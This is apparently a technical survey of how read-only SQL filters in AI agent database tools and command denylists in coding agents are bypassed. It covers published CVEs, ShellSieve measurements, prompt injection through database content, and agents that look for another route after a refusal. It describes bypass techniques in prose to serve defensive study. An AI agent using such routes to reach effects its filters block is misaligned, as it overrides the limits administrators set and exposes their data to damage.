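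The volunteers had planned for about two findings a week. They finished in February 2023, except for a few attacks they decided not to fix or could not fix themselves. The work delayed the next major version by a year. At one point they believed only a handful of attacks were left, but when they reran the whole collection, about 50 still got through. They had assumed that fixing one attack in a report would also fix the others in it. They now give each attack its own identifier and test.

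None of these exercises measured how often a filter catches real attacks or blocks harmless input. Halfond and colleagues call keyword checks a "pseudo-remedy" with a high rate of false alarms, but give no figure for that rate. They attribute the false alarms to ordinary text that contains SQL keywords and names such as O'Brian that contain a quotation mark. LevelBlue quotes a sqlmap developer's guess that blocking three common keywords would keep 95% of attackers away from a small site. The WAFFLED counts can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the authors removed duplicates from the bypasses but not from the requests.

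### Why parameterised queries do not solve the problem for agents

The standard cure for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which makes it unnecessary to recognise attacks. The programmer writes the SQL in advance and marks the place for each value:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`

The website sends this text and the visitor's value to the database separately. The database takes the query's structure from the programmer's text alone and only compares the value with `order_id`. If the visitor enters SQL, the database looks for an order with that text as its number and finds none. OWASP prefers this method and strongly discourages escaping, in which the programmer tries to neutralise special characters in the input.

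Parameterised queries stop input values from changing the query text a programmer has fixed. When an agent writes the whole query, there is no fixed text to protect, and Su and Wassermann's algorithm has the same limitation. A developer can require the agent to send values separately from the statement, which prevents errors when a customer's name contains a quotation mark. But the agent still chooses the statement, so it can delete an order by sending a DELETE with the order number as a separate value.

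Even if the developer writes the queries in advance, table names, column names and the sort order can't be parameters. For these, OWASP recommends an allowlist in the program's code that maps each permitted choice to fixed text. A reporting agent could use such a list to choose between sorting by date and by customer. OWASP also warns that someone can replace one legal value with another that they have no right to use. A fixed query that looks up any order by number will reveal any order to an agent that supplies its number.

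### Which lessons carry over

The five classes of failure also affect filters on agents' queries, because they arise from SQL and databases regardless of who writes the query. They reappear in published flaws in agent tools. As with the bug bounty, a lack of reports about an agent's filter may only mean that no capable tester has tried it.

The errors in reading web requests apply less directly to AI agents' queries. An MCP server that checks the exact string it is about to send to the database has no surrounding request to misread. The problem can return if a separate gateway inspects tool calls on their way to the server, because the gateway and the server may extract different strings from the same call.

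Many firewall rules are of little use for agents because they treat the presence of SQL as a warning sign. This works for a field that should contain a name, but an agent's query tool receives SQL every time. For example, a manager's question about late orders might lead to this harmless query:

`SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped_on > promised_on;`

It contains five special characters, enough to trigger the rule that CRS added after the 2011 challenge. A filter for agents has to distinguish permitted SQL from forbidden SQL, which is harder than distinguishing SQL from names.

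A bypass is also more serious in an agent's query tool than in a web firewall. The CRS maintainers point out that an attacker who gets past a firewall still needs a flaw in the website behind it. An agent needs no such flaw, because the tool is meant to run its SQL. Once a query passes the filter, only the database's privileges can stop it.

Filters can delay an agent less than they delay people. At one request every ten seconds, an agent would send 433 requests in about 72 minutes and 118 in about 20 minutes. The contest doesn't show how many requests an agent would need, but a developer can limit how many it sends. A server that suspends the agent after a few refusals and alerts a person would give the security team time to respond, which was the firewalls' main benefit against determined attackers.

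## Published flaws in database tools built for agents

Anthropic released its reference server for PostgreSQL on 19 November 2024, and eight days later a security researcher reported a flaw in its read-only mode. Since then, researchers have published similar flaws in many other database tools for agents. Most of these flaws have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

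Seven reports from 2025 and 2026 cover the main kinds of check. Datadog Security Labs found the flaw in Anthropic's server independently and published it on 21 August 2025. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, covers a flaw in ExecuteAutomation's server. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a flaw in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-12045* covers a flaw in the AI assistant in pgAdmin, a program for managing PostgreSQL databases. The other three reports cover flaws in Amazon's servers for PostgreSQL and MySQL. They are the AWS bulletin that recommends a dedicated database role, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) and AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026).

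| Product | Kind of check | Class of input missed | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server | Read-only transaction around each request | Several statements in one request | Any change that the database role could make | One statement per request, enforced by the database; never released in the official package |
| ExecuteAutomation's server (CVE-2025-59333) | First-word check | Several statements; functions with side effects | Interruption of other users' work; disclosure of their queries | No fixed version in OSV's entry |
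| ProxySQL (CVE-2026-48774) | Keyword denylist and first-word check | Several statements; statement types missing from the list | Changes to tables; administrative commands | Version 4.0.9 |
| pgAdmin's AI assistant (CVE-2026-12045) | Read-only transaction around each request | Several statements in one request | Changes to data; commands on the database's host if the role allows them | One statement, starting with one of six permitted words, still inside the transaction |
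| AWS's PostgreSQL server (CVE-2026-85787) | Keyword denylist | Functions and spellings missing from the list | Changes to data in read-only mode | Version 1.1.7, with a longer list and better matching |
| AWS's PostgreSQL server (CVE-2026-87911) | The same denylist | A statement that exchanges data with an operating system program | Commands on the database's host if the role allows them | Version 1.1.7, which blocks the statement in every mode |
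| AWS's MySQL server (CVE-2026-85788) | Keyword denylist | Comments in place of spaces | Reading and writing of files | Version 1.0.23 |

A single working bypass proves that the tested version does not fully block an effect, even if it stops thousands of other requests.

### Several statements in one request

Anthropic's server relied on a read-only transaction instead of a syntactic filter. It started the transaction before each query and rolled it back afterwards, so the wording of a write didn't matter. When Datadog's researchers tried a plain statement that would delete all the tables, PostgreSQL refused it.

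The server's developers had assumed that each request would contain one statement, but the database driver accepted several. A request could therefore end the read-only transaction with its first statement and change data with the next. The change was permanent because the transaction had already ended when the server tried to cancel it. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user claims to be preparing a migration and asks for a query to be run exactly as written. The agent passes on the query, which deletes every table.

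PostgreSQL enforced the read-only transaction correctly, but any request could end the transaction. This violated Schneider's condition that a program must not be able to alter its monitor.

Datadog's patch sends the query as a prepared statement. PostgreSQL allows only one SQL statement in each, so the server doesn't need to count them itself. Counting semicolons would be unreliable because they can also appear inside a quoted value or a comment. The patch also closes the connection after every call so that one call's settings can't affect the next.

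The repair reached users slowly. Datadog sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. Eight days later it sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server and released the fix the same day. Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the project on 29 May, six months after the first report, but never released a fixed package. In August, the flawed package still had about 21,000 downloads a week on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

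Other developers made the same assumption. Node.js Security reported it in an MCP server from the database company Xata, whose maintainers then removed the server from their code. It also appeared in the assistant in pgAdmin versions 9.13 to 9.15. An attacker needed only to write text where the assistant might read it, such as in a row or a table comment. That text could lead the model to send a request that ended the transaction and then made changes with the user's privileges. Enginsight lists the flaw's severity as 9 out of 10.

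pgAdmin's developers kept the transaction and added a check in front of it. The query must now contain exactly one statement, and its first word must be one of six, such as SELECT or SHOW. A first-word check is weak by itself because a permitted statement can contain a write or call a function that performs one. In pgAdmin, the read-only transaction still catches those writes. The first-word check in turn refuses the statements that could end the transaction, so each control covers a weakness in the other.

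ProxySQL's tool did not use a read-only transaction. It refused any request that contained a word on a fixed list, and accepted the rest if they began with a permitted word. It then sent the original text over a connection that allowed several statements, so a request that began with a harmless SELECT could also run other statements, as long as they contained none of the listed words.

Sawicki confirmed the flaw in the official packages of all three affected releases by renaming a table through the supposedly read-only tool. The tool's reply contained only the result of the harmless SELECT, so Sawicki had to inspect the database directly to confirm the change. The list omitted renaming and at least four other kinds of statement with side effects.

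Sawicki recommends turning off multiple statements on the connection, parsing each query and using a read-only database account. The first measure would have stopped the demonstrated attack without any change to the word list, but it would not have stopped a single SELECT that calls a harmful function.

### Functions behind a permitted first word

ExecuteAutomation's server also had that second problem. Its read tool checked only that the query began with SELECT. A SELECT can call functions that act on the database or on other users, but the developers had assumed that it only retrieves data.

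Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, demonstrated it with a built-in PostgreSQL function. Tal started a long-running query, used the read tool to find it in PostgreSQL's list of current activity, and then ended it with another read request. No rows changed, so a test that only compared the tables before and after would have missed the interruption to someone else's work. The list of current activity also disclosed what other users were running.

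Tal advises developers not to rely on a query's first word, to refuse requests that contain several statements, and to have users set narrow permissions in the database. OSV's entry lists every version up to 1.1.0 as affected and names no fixed version. Node.js Security's *How to Bypass Access Control in PostgreSQL in Simple PSQL MCP Server* describes another server whose simple text filter failed because of PostgreSQL functions.

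Researchers at the security company Akamai found two more servers that checked only the start of a query. One was StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, a database for fast analysis of incoming data. It accepted any query that began with SELECT, and when run over a network it accepted requests from anyone who could reach it. A query's first word doesn't show which table the query reads, so this check could not prevent disclosure of data. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree added a login option, which makes the server harder to reach, but Akamai reports that the weak check remained in the code.

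The other server was for Apache Doris, also an analytics database. Its query tool took a database name as a separate argument and put it, unchecked, in front of the query. The validator then examined only the first part of the combined text. Apache issued a patch in December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported the flaw. An allowlist of valid database names, which OWASP recommends where parameterised queries can't be used, would have prevented this injection.

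### The keyword list in AWS's PostgreSQL server

AWS's PostgreSQL server starts in read-only mode unless the person installing it allows writes. In that mode, it searches each query for words that change data, such as INSERT and DROP, and for patterns that suggest an injection attack. In March 2026, the blogger kakakakakku (2026) asked it to run a function that only makes PostgreSQL wait for ten seconds. The server rejected the query with the error "Your query contains risky injection patterns". This makes the list look thorough, since many developers wouldn't think to forbid a function that waits.

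The list omitted some dangerous features of PostgreSQL and missed some ways of writing the ones it named, though its developers had assumed it was complete in both respects. AWS released version 1.1.7, with five fixes, on 25 June 2026.

Three of the repairs dealt with features missing from the old list. The list forbade the SET statement, which changes a session's settings, but not a function that does the same job. The function's name contains "set", but the filter looked for SET only as a separate word. Matching whole words is reasonable, because a filter that looked for the letters anywhere would refuse every query containing OFFSET, a common word for skipping rows. The ModSecurity rules contained the same compromise in 2011, and a contestant exploited it. AWS added the function to the list, along with a rule that protects two security settings even when the server allows writes.

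The old list also omitted a family of functions that connect the database's machine to other machines. A query could use them to reach internal addresses that outsiders can't, including a cloud service that provides information about the machine. The new version blocks these functions in every mode. It also blocks a statement that exchanges data between the database and a program on the host. AWS gave the earlier failure to block this statement its own identifier, CVE-2026-87911, because it let a request run operating system commands. This was possible only on PostgreSQL installations that customers managed themselves, and only if the server's database role was a superuser or had a special privilege to run programs.

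The remaining repairs changed how the filter matches text. PostgreSQL accepts function names in quotation marks, but the filter's patterns matched only unquoted names, so a query could call a forbidden function by quoting its name. AWS's server now removes those quotation marks before it searches. The filter also tidied each query before looking for suspicious comments, which removed some of the comment markers it was supposed to find. The new version checks the original text too. ModSecurity's developers had made a similar repair after the 2011 challenge.

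All five repairs fix only the gaps that people had found. The filter is still a denylist, so another missing function or unfamiliar spelling would get past version 1.1.7, just as the earlier ones got past version 1.1.6. An allowlist avoids this weakness in principle, although Forkast reports that a syntax-tree allowlist in another PostgreSQL tool also missed a case (CVE-2026-85620).

AWS published its first bulletin about these flaws on 4 September, ten weeks after it released the fixes. In that time, anyone could compare the two versions of this open-source package and see what the old list had missed. Users who waited for a security notice had no reason to hurry to update. Different people received credit for the two CVEs, which suggests that more than one group had been finding gaps in the same list.

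### Comments in AWS's MySQL server

AWS's MySQL server had a parser mismatch, meaning its filter and the database read the same text differently. MySQL allows a comment in place of a space between two words, but the filter's regular expressions did not treat the comment as a space, according to stack.watch's *aws aws-labs-mysql-mcp-server CVE-2026-85788 in Aws and Amazon Products* (2026). Forbidden phrases, including some that read or write files, could therefore pass the filter if a comment separated their words.

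This kind of failure was already known from the 2011 ModSecurity challenge. The developers of the MySQL filter had assumed that words in a query are separated only by characters that regular expressions treat as whitespace. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.0.23 and also advises users not to give the server's database account MySQL's privilege to read and write files unless the account needs it.

### Read-only mode as a best-effort safeguard

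AWS describes the MySQL server's read-only mode as "a best-effort safeguard" and no substitute for correct database permissions. It considers the configured MySQL user's permissions the effective boundary. AWS adds that customers install the package themselves and choose the account it uses.

Sawicki rejects a similar defence of ProxySQL, that a tool for running SQL had simply run SQL. Although the damage did depend on the account's privileges, the documentation presented the tool as read-only, and callers had permission to use it on those terms. An administrator might have given some callers access precisely because they were not supposed to make changes.

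These positions agree on how the software behaves but differ on whether users may rely on the words "read-only". AWS's description is safer for an administrator to act on, because the filter can fail without warning, but it makes the mode less valuable. The filter is only a second layer of protection for users who have already restricted the database account, and AWS advises against depending on it, even though users who have not restricted the account need it most.

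Redpanda, a data company, offers a PostgreSQL tool for agents that refuses certain locking functions by name. Its documentation warns that a connection can still reach one of these functions indirectly and calls the refusal "a safeguard rather than a guarantee". Like AWS, Redpanda recommends connecting with a restricted database user.

### How many tools fail

The seven flaws are weak evidence of how common such failures are, because researchers publish the bypasses they find and rarely report the tools they failed to break. Surveys of many tools should give a better estimate, but two published in 2026 appear to conflict.

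In the talk *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, given on 24 September, Hildebrand (2026) reported finding vulnerabilities in 18 of 19 SQL servers advertised as read-only, each within 30 minutes. According to the talk's summary, someone could use a customer service chatbot connected to such a server to change product prices or users' passwords.

*MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026), a post on the blog of the analytics company Draxlr, gives a lower figure from July. It reports that Hildebrand had by then found ways past read-only mode in 14 servers, including MariaDB's official one, but it doesn't give the number tested. The post promotes an alternative to building such a server, and it dates Datadog's report eight months late, so Hildebrand's own figure is better to use.

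Vivek's post is still useful for its three categories of failure: incomplete denylists, checks that let through several statements or a write within a larger query, and tool arguments pasted directly into SQL. The last is ordinary SQL injection, and parameterised queries would fix most of those cases. A count of vulnerable servers therefore combines faults in the read-only check with faults in the code around it.

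Akamai's researchers looked at about 300 official MCP servers and reported vulnerabilities in three. The Pinot and Doris servers had weak checks on queries. The third flaw, in a server from Alibaba, was unrelated to SQL filtering and let anyone search descriptions of a database's tables without logging in.

The proportions are about 95% for Hildebrand and 1% for Akamai, but they measure different things. Hildebrand examined only servers that accept SQL and claim to be read-only. Akamai's 300 servers connect agents to all kinds of services, and its researchers searched them with an automated tool. The researchers also call the three vulnerable servers representative samples of a wider problem, so the group may contain more.

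Neither proportion is an estimate of how often read-only checks fail, because Hildebrand's summary omits how the 19 servers were chosen and Akamai doesn't say how many of its 300 had such a check. Hildebrand's result does show that failures aren't confined to a few careless projects and that some can be found very quickly. Estimating the failure rate for each kind of check would require testing a random sample of servers, grouped by the check they use, with the same effort.

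### From published bypass to actual harm

None of the seven reports describes an attack on a database in real use. The researchers demonstrated their bypasses on test systems, and AWS's bulletins cover only what an attacker might be able to do. This is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because an administrator may not recognise a harmful query sent through an MCP server. It reaches the database under the server's own account, like every legitimate query. In ProxySQL's case, even the tool's reply looked normal.

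The conditions for an attack also vary widely. To attack pgAdmin's assistant, someone had to write instructions where the assistant would read them, and the model had to follow them. An attacker could send requests directly to ProxySQL, without involving a model, if the tool was switched on, reachable and set up without a login. In both cases, the database account's privileges limited the harm, but the reports contain no data on how many people had connected their tools with powerful accounts.

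None of the seven reports describes an agent working out a bypass by itself. In those that involve a model, the model only passes on SQL that an attacker has prepared. The evidence is therefore most relevant to prompt injection, and it does not show whether an agent would find the same bypass on its own after a refusal. Akamai's automated tool did use AI to find flaws, but its developers built it for that purpose, whereas an agent with a reporting task is not told to look for flaws.

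An agent would come across some of these bypasses more easily than others. Programmers often send several statements together or call functions that change data, and a model might do either while looking for another way to finish a task, without intending to defeat a filter. It has much less reason to use comments in place of spaces unless it is trying to get past a pattern.

The wording of the refusal may matter too. When a write failed in Anthropic's server, PostgreSQL's error message gave the read-only transaction as the reason, and a model that can write SQL can also write the command that ends a transaction. The error that kakakakakku received from AWS's server mentioned risky patterns but did not identify one, so a model would have to guess which part of the query caused the refusal, or read the filter's public source code if it had access.

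## Measurements of command denylists in coding agents

The largest published counts of filter failures are for shell commands, not SQL. A coding agent writes and tests software on a developer's computer, largely by sending commands to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Many developers give their agent a denylist of commands and store it with the project. Thousands of these lists are public on GitHub, so researchers can test a large sample with the same method, which the surveys of SQL servers did not do.

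Most coding agents refuse any command on a denylist, run any command on an allowlist and send everything else to a reviewer, usually the developer but sometimes a language model. If a command matches more than one list, the denylist takes priority.

### How ShellSieve tests a denylist

Chen and Lin built a program called ShellSieve to look for gaps in denylists. They found 24,453 GitHub repositories with denylists for Claude Code and sampled 1,000 at random, then added 573 lists for the open-source agent OpenCode and 136 for OpenAI's Codex. The 1,709 lists contain 13,332 rules, or about eight each.

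The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. These leave traces on the disk or in the output that a program can check. The study omits network operations because they would have required simulated servers.

One project's list has six rules that each forbid a common text program from opening files with `.env` in their names. Developers often keep passwords in these files. Chen and Lin infer that the list's author wanted to stop the agent from printing them at all. ShellSieve then checks whether other programs on the computer can print them.

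The study used a standard installation of Debian Linux. For each program on it, ShellSieve gives the program's documentation to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, and prompts it to identify which of the seven operations the program can perform without a second command. The model proposes exact arguments, and ShellSieve runs the command on a test file in a sandbox. It tests reading by putting a marker in the file and checking for it in the output, and tests deletion by checking whether the file is gone. If a proposal fails, ShellSieve returns the error to the model, which can revise the command up to five times.

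ShellSieve uses the same procedure to determine which operations a denylist's rules block. An unlisted program that can perform one of those operations counts as a bypass. A language model may propose options that don't exist, but these fail in the sandbox, so the confirmed bypasses do work on that machine. The model may also miss some bypasses, so the counts are a lower bound. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, or about 1.5 cents per list.

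### How many alternatives the lists missed

For each of seven operations, Chen and Lin took the denylists that blocked at least one way of performing it and counted how many missed at least one other way. The share ranged from 69.0% for one operation to 98.6% for another.

The rates were high throughout. Chen and Lin found rates above 44.4% in every group of projects when they grouped them by number of GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and above 46.2% for every agent. Projects with at least 1,000 stars had the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, but the sample contains only 11 such projects, so a single list can change their rate by nine percentage points or more.

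Chen and Lin also counted how many more programs an author would have to block to close the gaps for each operation.

| Operation | Additional programs to block, on average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Create a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Write to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Delete a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copy a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Change the owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Change permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

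The spread reflects how many programs have a reason to perform each operation. Most programs that work with files have to read them, and many can print what they read, but few need to change permissions. A denylist is therefore more practical for blocking permission changes, since someone writing one could plausibly find the three missing programs and keep the list current. To block reads, they would have to find more than 200 programs, many of which the agent may need for its work, and check again whenever someone installs new software.

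Three programs missing from a denylist are as useful as 217 to someone who knows the list. The number matters more for an agent that tries alternatives without knowing the list, because more missing programs make it more likely to find one.

The counts are of programs, not rules. Claude Code accepts a wildcard in place of the program's name, so one rule could block any command that mentions a certain file. But Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile", because the same argument can be written in several ways.

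Adding rules also blocks more harmless commands. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a research group that used deny rules to keep a coding agent away from part of the group's code. In seven weeks of ordinary work, the rules caused 64 refusals. In 54 of them, the agent had joined several commands in one line, and the rules blocked the whole line although only one command contained a forbidden term. The refusals can't show how well the rules protected the code, since they don't include commands that got past the rules.

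### Why authors missed them

Chen and Lin tested three possible causes. The first was that denylist authors don't know the missing programs exist. Using Debian's survey of which software people install, they found that less popular programs were more likely to be bypasses, except for deletion, where popularity made almost no difference.

The second explanation was that denylist authors deliberately leave useful programs off the list. The 35 programs that could perform several of the seven operations bypassed a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for the 109 programs that could perform only one. Chen and Lin take this as support for the explanation. But a program that can perform more operations has more chances to count as a bypass, so the difference would probably exist even if no author had left programs off deliberately.

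They rejected the third explanation, that a program's apparent purpose hides what it can do. Among programs whose short community-written summary mentions an operation, 40.1% were bypasses, compared with 5.7% of the others. This comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it includes programs that can't perform the operation, and a program whose summary mentions reading files is more likely to be able to read them. A better test would compare only programs that can perform the operation. Still, the result shows that some of the missing programs were easy to find in ordinary documentation.

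### What the percentages assume

Because Chen and Lin infer developers' aims from their rules, some lists probably look worse than they are. The seven operations do not include running code. If a developer blocks a programming language's interpreter so that the agent can't run arbitrary scripts, ShellSieve records that the list blocks reading, writing and deleting files, because an interpreter can do all three. It then counts the list as incomplete if a file viewer is still available, even though the developer may not have wanted to block file viewers. The study doesn't show how often this happened.

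The study also assumes an attacker who knows the denylist and can dictate the agent's commands through prompt injection. It is realistic to assume the attacker knows these lists, since anyone can read them on GitHub, but less so for a company's private list. Against such an attacker, it makes sense to count a list as a failure whether it misses one program or 200. The study doesn't measure what share of a model's own mistakes a list stops, which could be high even for a list with many gaps.

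A command that gets past the denylist may still need a reviewer's approval before it runs. Chen and Lin give this review little weight because users approve 93% of requests, a figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That figure doesn't show how often users approve harmful requests, since most requests may deserve approval. The same article reports that the model Anthropic uses as a reviewer missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Anthropic also describes the built-in list in which Chen and Lin found a gap as "best-effort" and acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

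The study shows that alternatives to blocked commands exist, but not that an agent would choose them during an ordinary task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found them because ShellSieve prompted it to look for them, supplied the manuals and returned the errors. Any agent built on a similar model could presumably do the same at little cost.

### Filters that check different text from what the shell runs

ShellSieve assumes that agents apply their rules perfectly. In practice, a shell rewrites a command before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs nested commands to get their output. This creates a parser mismatch, in which a filter that searches the original text checks something different from what will run.

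Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey that the security company published in June 2026, tested eleven popular open-source agents for this weakness and for similar ones. It found ten of the eleven exploitable, but for four different reasons:

- Hermes, opencode and Goose compared patterns with the raw text of the command.
- Cline and Roo Code split the command into words first, which stopped some attacks but not all.
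- Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter had no text filter by default and relied on a person's approval, which users can switch off.
- OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in a disposable container, which users can also switch off.

Only the first five are evidence about text filters. Adversa AI's researchers extracted the matching code from these agents and tested it with commands designed to get through, so the results don't estimate how often the filters fail in ordinary use. opencode let through all 16 of its test commands, Goose 22 of 23, and Roo Code 4 of 18. Cline let through 8 of 13 commands when it used only a denylist, and 2 of the same 13 when it also used an allowlist.

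A successful attack also required the model to write the harmful command and the agent to run it without human approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests to run destructive commands but wrote such commands when they appeared to be part of routine project work.

Continue was the exception. Its filter splits a command into words as the shell would and examines nested commands. It asks for approval if the command contains variables or passes text to an interpreter, and it always blocks a short list of destructive commands. None of 21 test commands ran without approval. Adversa AI calls the design sound but reports that it can miss some nested commands and some destructive options of ordinary programs, so it is not sound in the strict sense of never accepting a harmful request.

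Continue's protection also depends on someone answering its questions, which are frequent because harmless commands often contain variables. The command-line version has an automatic mode that skips these questions. In that mode, 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run. The other six, which were on the list of destructive commands, stayed blocked.

### Cursor's withdrawal of its denylist

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, once let the agent run any command automatically unless it was on the user's denylist. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (July 2025) reported that the agent could bypass the list by encoding a command, running it inside another shell, putting it in a script file, or adding quotation marks that the shell later removes. Each method exploited the assumption that a forbidden program's name would appear openly in the command. Users couldn't block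 the last method by adding entries to the denylist, because there are unlimited ways to add quotation marks. *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, describes a simpler failure with no attacker, in which the agent ran a forbidden program with a setting written before its name.

Cursor first told Backslash Security that users should also have put the shells on their denylists. It then removed the denylist feature in version 1.3. Cursor's *Changelog* describes the removal "in favor of allowlists" as a security improvement.

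Cursor's allowlist had similar flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that versions before 1.3 accepted a forbidden command nested inside a permitted one. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a flaw in later versions, fixed in 2.0, which did not account for another way in which shells expand text. In both cases, the filter checked the permitted command but not everything else the shell would run. *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, by the researcher danusminimus, reports that the allowlist also did not treat commands built into the shell as sensitive. Cursor learned of this flaw in August 2025 and released a fix in January 2026.

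An allowlist helps only if the filter correctly identifies every program that a command will start. Cursor has since added controls that don't depend on this. *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor's announcement of a version 2.0 feature, describes a sandbox that stops commands from using the network or writing outside the project and a temporary folder. If a model doesn't support the sandbox, the editor uses the allowlist instead. Cursor now describes its settings for automatic commands, including the allowlist, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

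### Claude Code's allowlist and deny rules

Claude Code's lists have failed in several ways too. It runs some commands without asking because they normally only read data, and it used to check their options against a denylist. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, a report from the security company GMO Flatt Security, describes eight ways past this check:

- Three used features that the denylist's authors had left out.
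- One used a shortened form of a forbidden option, which the authors had assumed would appear in full.
- One used a text program's own small language, which can start other programs.
- Two exploited differences between how the filter and the program or shell divided a command into arguments.
- One used the shell's replacement of variables, which the filter did not recognise.

Anthropic fixed all eight in version 1.0.93 by replacing the denylist with an allowlist. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), exploiting them normally required getting text into the material the model was reading.

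In an earlier flaw, the default allowlist was so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without approval, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025). Anthropic fixed this through an automatic update. OpenAI also warns Codex users about allowing too much, and recommends allowing specific commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, instead of everything a programming language's interpreter can do.

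Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* describes a different problem, which affected users' own deny rules. Checking very long commands had made Claude Code freeze, so Anthropic's engineers stopped checking each part of commands with more than 50 parts. They assumed that no legitimate command would be that long and had the program ask the user for approval instead. As a result, a command that a deny rule should have blocked only triggered an approval request, which some automated setups accept automatically. Adversa AI recommended refusing commands over the limit, or checking the deny rules before applying it. It reports that Anthropic apparently fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, in April 2026.

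Claude Code now applies deny rules to each part of a joined command and to nested commands. But Anthropic warns in its current documentation that a rule covers the form in which the model usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however the agent writes a command.

### How far the results apply to SQL

The percentages from ShellSieve don't apply to SQL filters, because the number of ways to produce a blocked effect depends on the language and on what is installed. At first sight, SQL seems easier to cover, because a database accepts a fixed set of statement types, listed in its manual, and only a few of them delete rows. In this respect, blocking deletion in SQL is more like blocking permission changes in a shell than blocking reads there.

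The SQL denylists in published tools were incomplete despite SQL's short vocabulary. ProxySQL's list omitted at least five types of statement with side effects. One reason may be that developers who use SELECT and UPDATE every day rarely need the others, which would fit Chen and Lin's finding that authors miss less familiar programs.

Functions make SQL's vocabulary much larger. They correspond to the programs installed on a computer, and an administrator can add more by installing an extension or writing a stored procedure. Several of the gaps in AWS's PostgreSQL server were functions missing from its list. Bypasses that depend on how a shell rewrites text don't apply directly to SQL, but SQL has its own ways to write the same request differently, such as comments and quoted names.

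A ShellSieve-style test may be easier to run on a given database than on a computer, because the database's system catalogues list every installed function. A developer could have a model propose calls from the documentation, then run each one on a disposable copy of the database and record what changed. The developer would also have to check for effects outside the tables, because some harmful functions change no rows. The results would apply only to that installation, so the developer would need to repeat the test after every upgrade or new extension.

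## How agents respond when a request is refused

Unlike the model in ShellSieve, an agent with an ordinary task is not prompted to look for ways around a denylist. When the filter refuses a request partway through that task, what the agent does next determines whether the blocked effect still occurs.

### Three ways to continue

Suppose a manager asks the reporting agent for the number of late orders in each region. The agent starts by creating a table for its intermediate results, and the filter refuses the CREATE statement. The agent now has three options:

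- It can stop, and either explain why or ask for permission.
- It can rewrite the request within the rule, for example by calculating the numbers in a single SELECT that creates nothing.
- It can seek the blocked effect another way, for example by looking for a function that will create the table.

After a refusal, an agent may rewrite its request to follow the rule and finish the task without the blocked effect, or it may seek that effect another way. These look much alike in a log, because in both cases a refused request is followed by an accepted one with the same purpose. To tell them apart, someone has to know what the filter's author wanted to prevent, and a list of forbidden words doesn't record that.

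Some tasks cannot be completed by rewriting the refused command as a read-only query. If the manager asks the agent to correct an order's status, for example, the agent has to change data. When that change is blocked, the agent must either stop or seek the same effect another way.

### How the responses determine a filter's value

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the agent. Let *d* be the share of harmful first requests that the filter refuses. After a refusal, let *b* be the share of agents that seek the blocked effect another way, and *q* the share of those that find a bypass before they give up. The share of cases that end in the blocked effect is then

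(1 − *d*) + *d* × *b* × *q*

A harmful effect can occur because the filter misses the agent's first request or because the agent finds a bypass after a refusal. Suppose the filter refuses 95% of harmful first requests, and 80% of agents that persist after a refusal eventually find a bypass. If only 2% of refused agents persist, the effect occurs in about 6.5% of cases. If 90% persist, it occurs in about 73%.

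Adding words to the list helps in the first situation but hardly at all in the second. If the filter refused 99% of first requests instead of 95%, the figures would fall to about 2.6% and 72%. To protect against persistent agents, a developer has to make bypasses harder to find or make the agents less persistent.

These numbers are invented, and no published experiment has measured *b* and *q* separately for SQL filters. The available experiments show that *b* can be close to zero or one, depending on the task and instructions.

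### A refusal that improved the query

In one controlled experiment, an agent met refusals while querying a database. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway that sits between an agent and a company's reporting tables and limits how much a single approved task can disclose in total. The gateway counts the distinct values it returns, the stored data those answers depend on, and the distinct conditions and results of the queries. It refuses a query if answering it would push any of these counts over its limit. Because these refusals depend on running totals, they differ from those of a text filter.

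Wu gave an off-the-shelf coding assistant, running on Anthropic's Claude models, access to a table of ten expense receipts. At each of up to twenty steps, the agent saw a list of the columns, its objective and everything that had happened so far, and replied with one SQL statement or a final answer. The prompt did not describe the limits. FactGate controlled the queries in 18 of the 36 runs. In the other 18, the only control was row-level security, a database rule that restricted the agent to one department's rows.

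In half the runs under each control, the agent had a harmless objective. It had to report how many receipts the department had in all, and identify each one worth 1,000 or more along with its amount. It first counted the rows, then asked for all of them, sorted by amount. Row-level security allowed this. FactGate refused the full list at step 2 in all nine runs because returning it would have released more than the ten values the task allowed.

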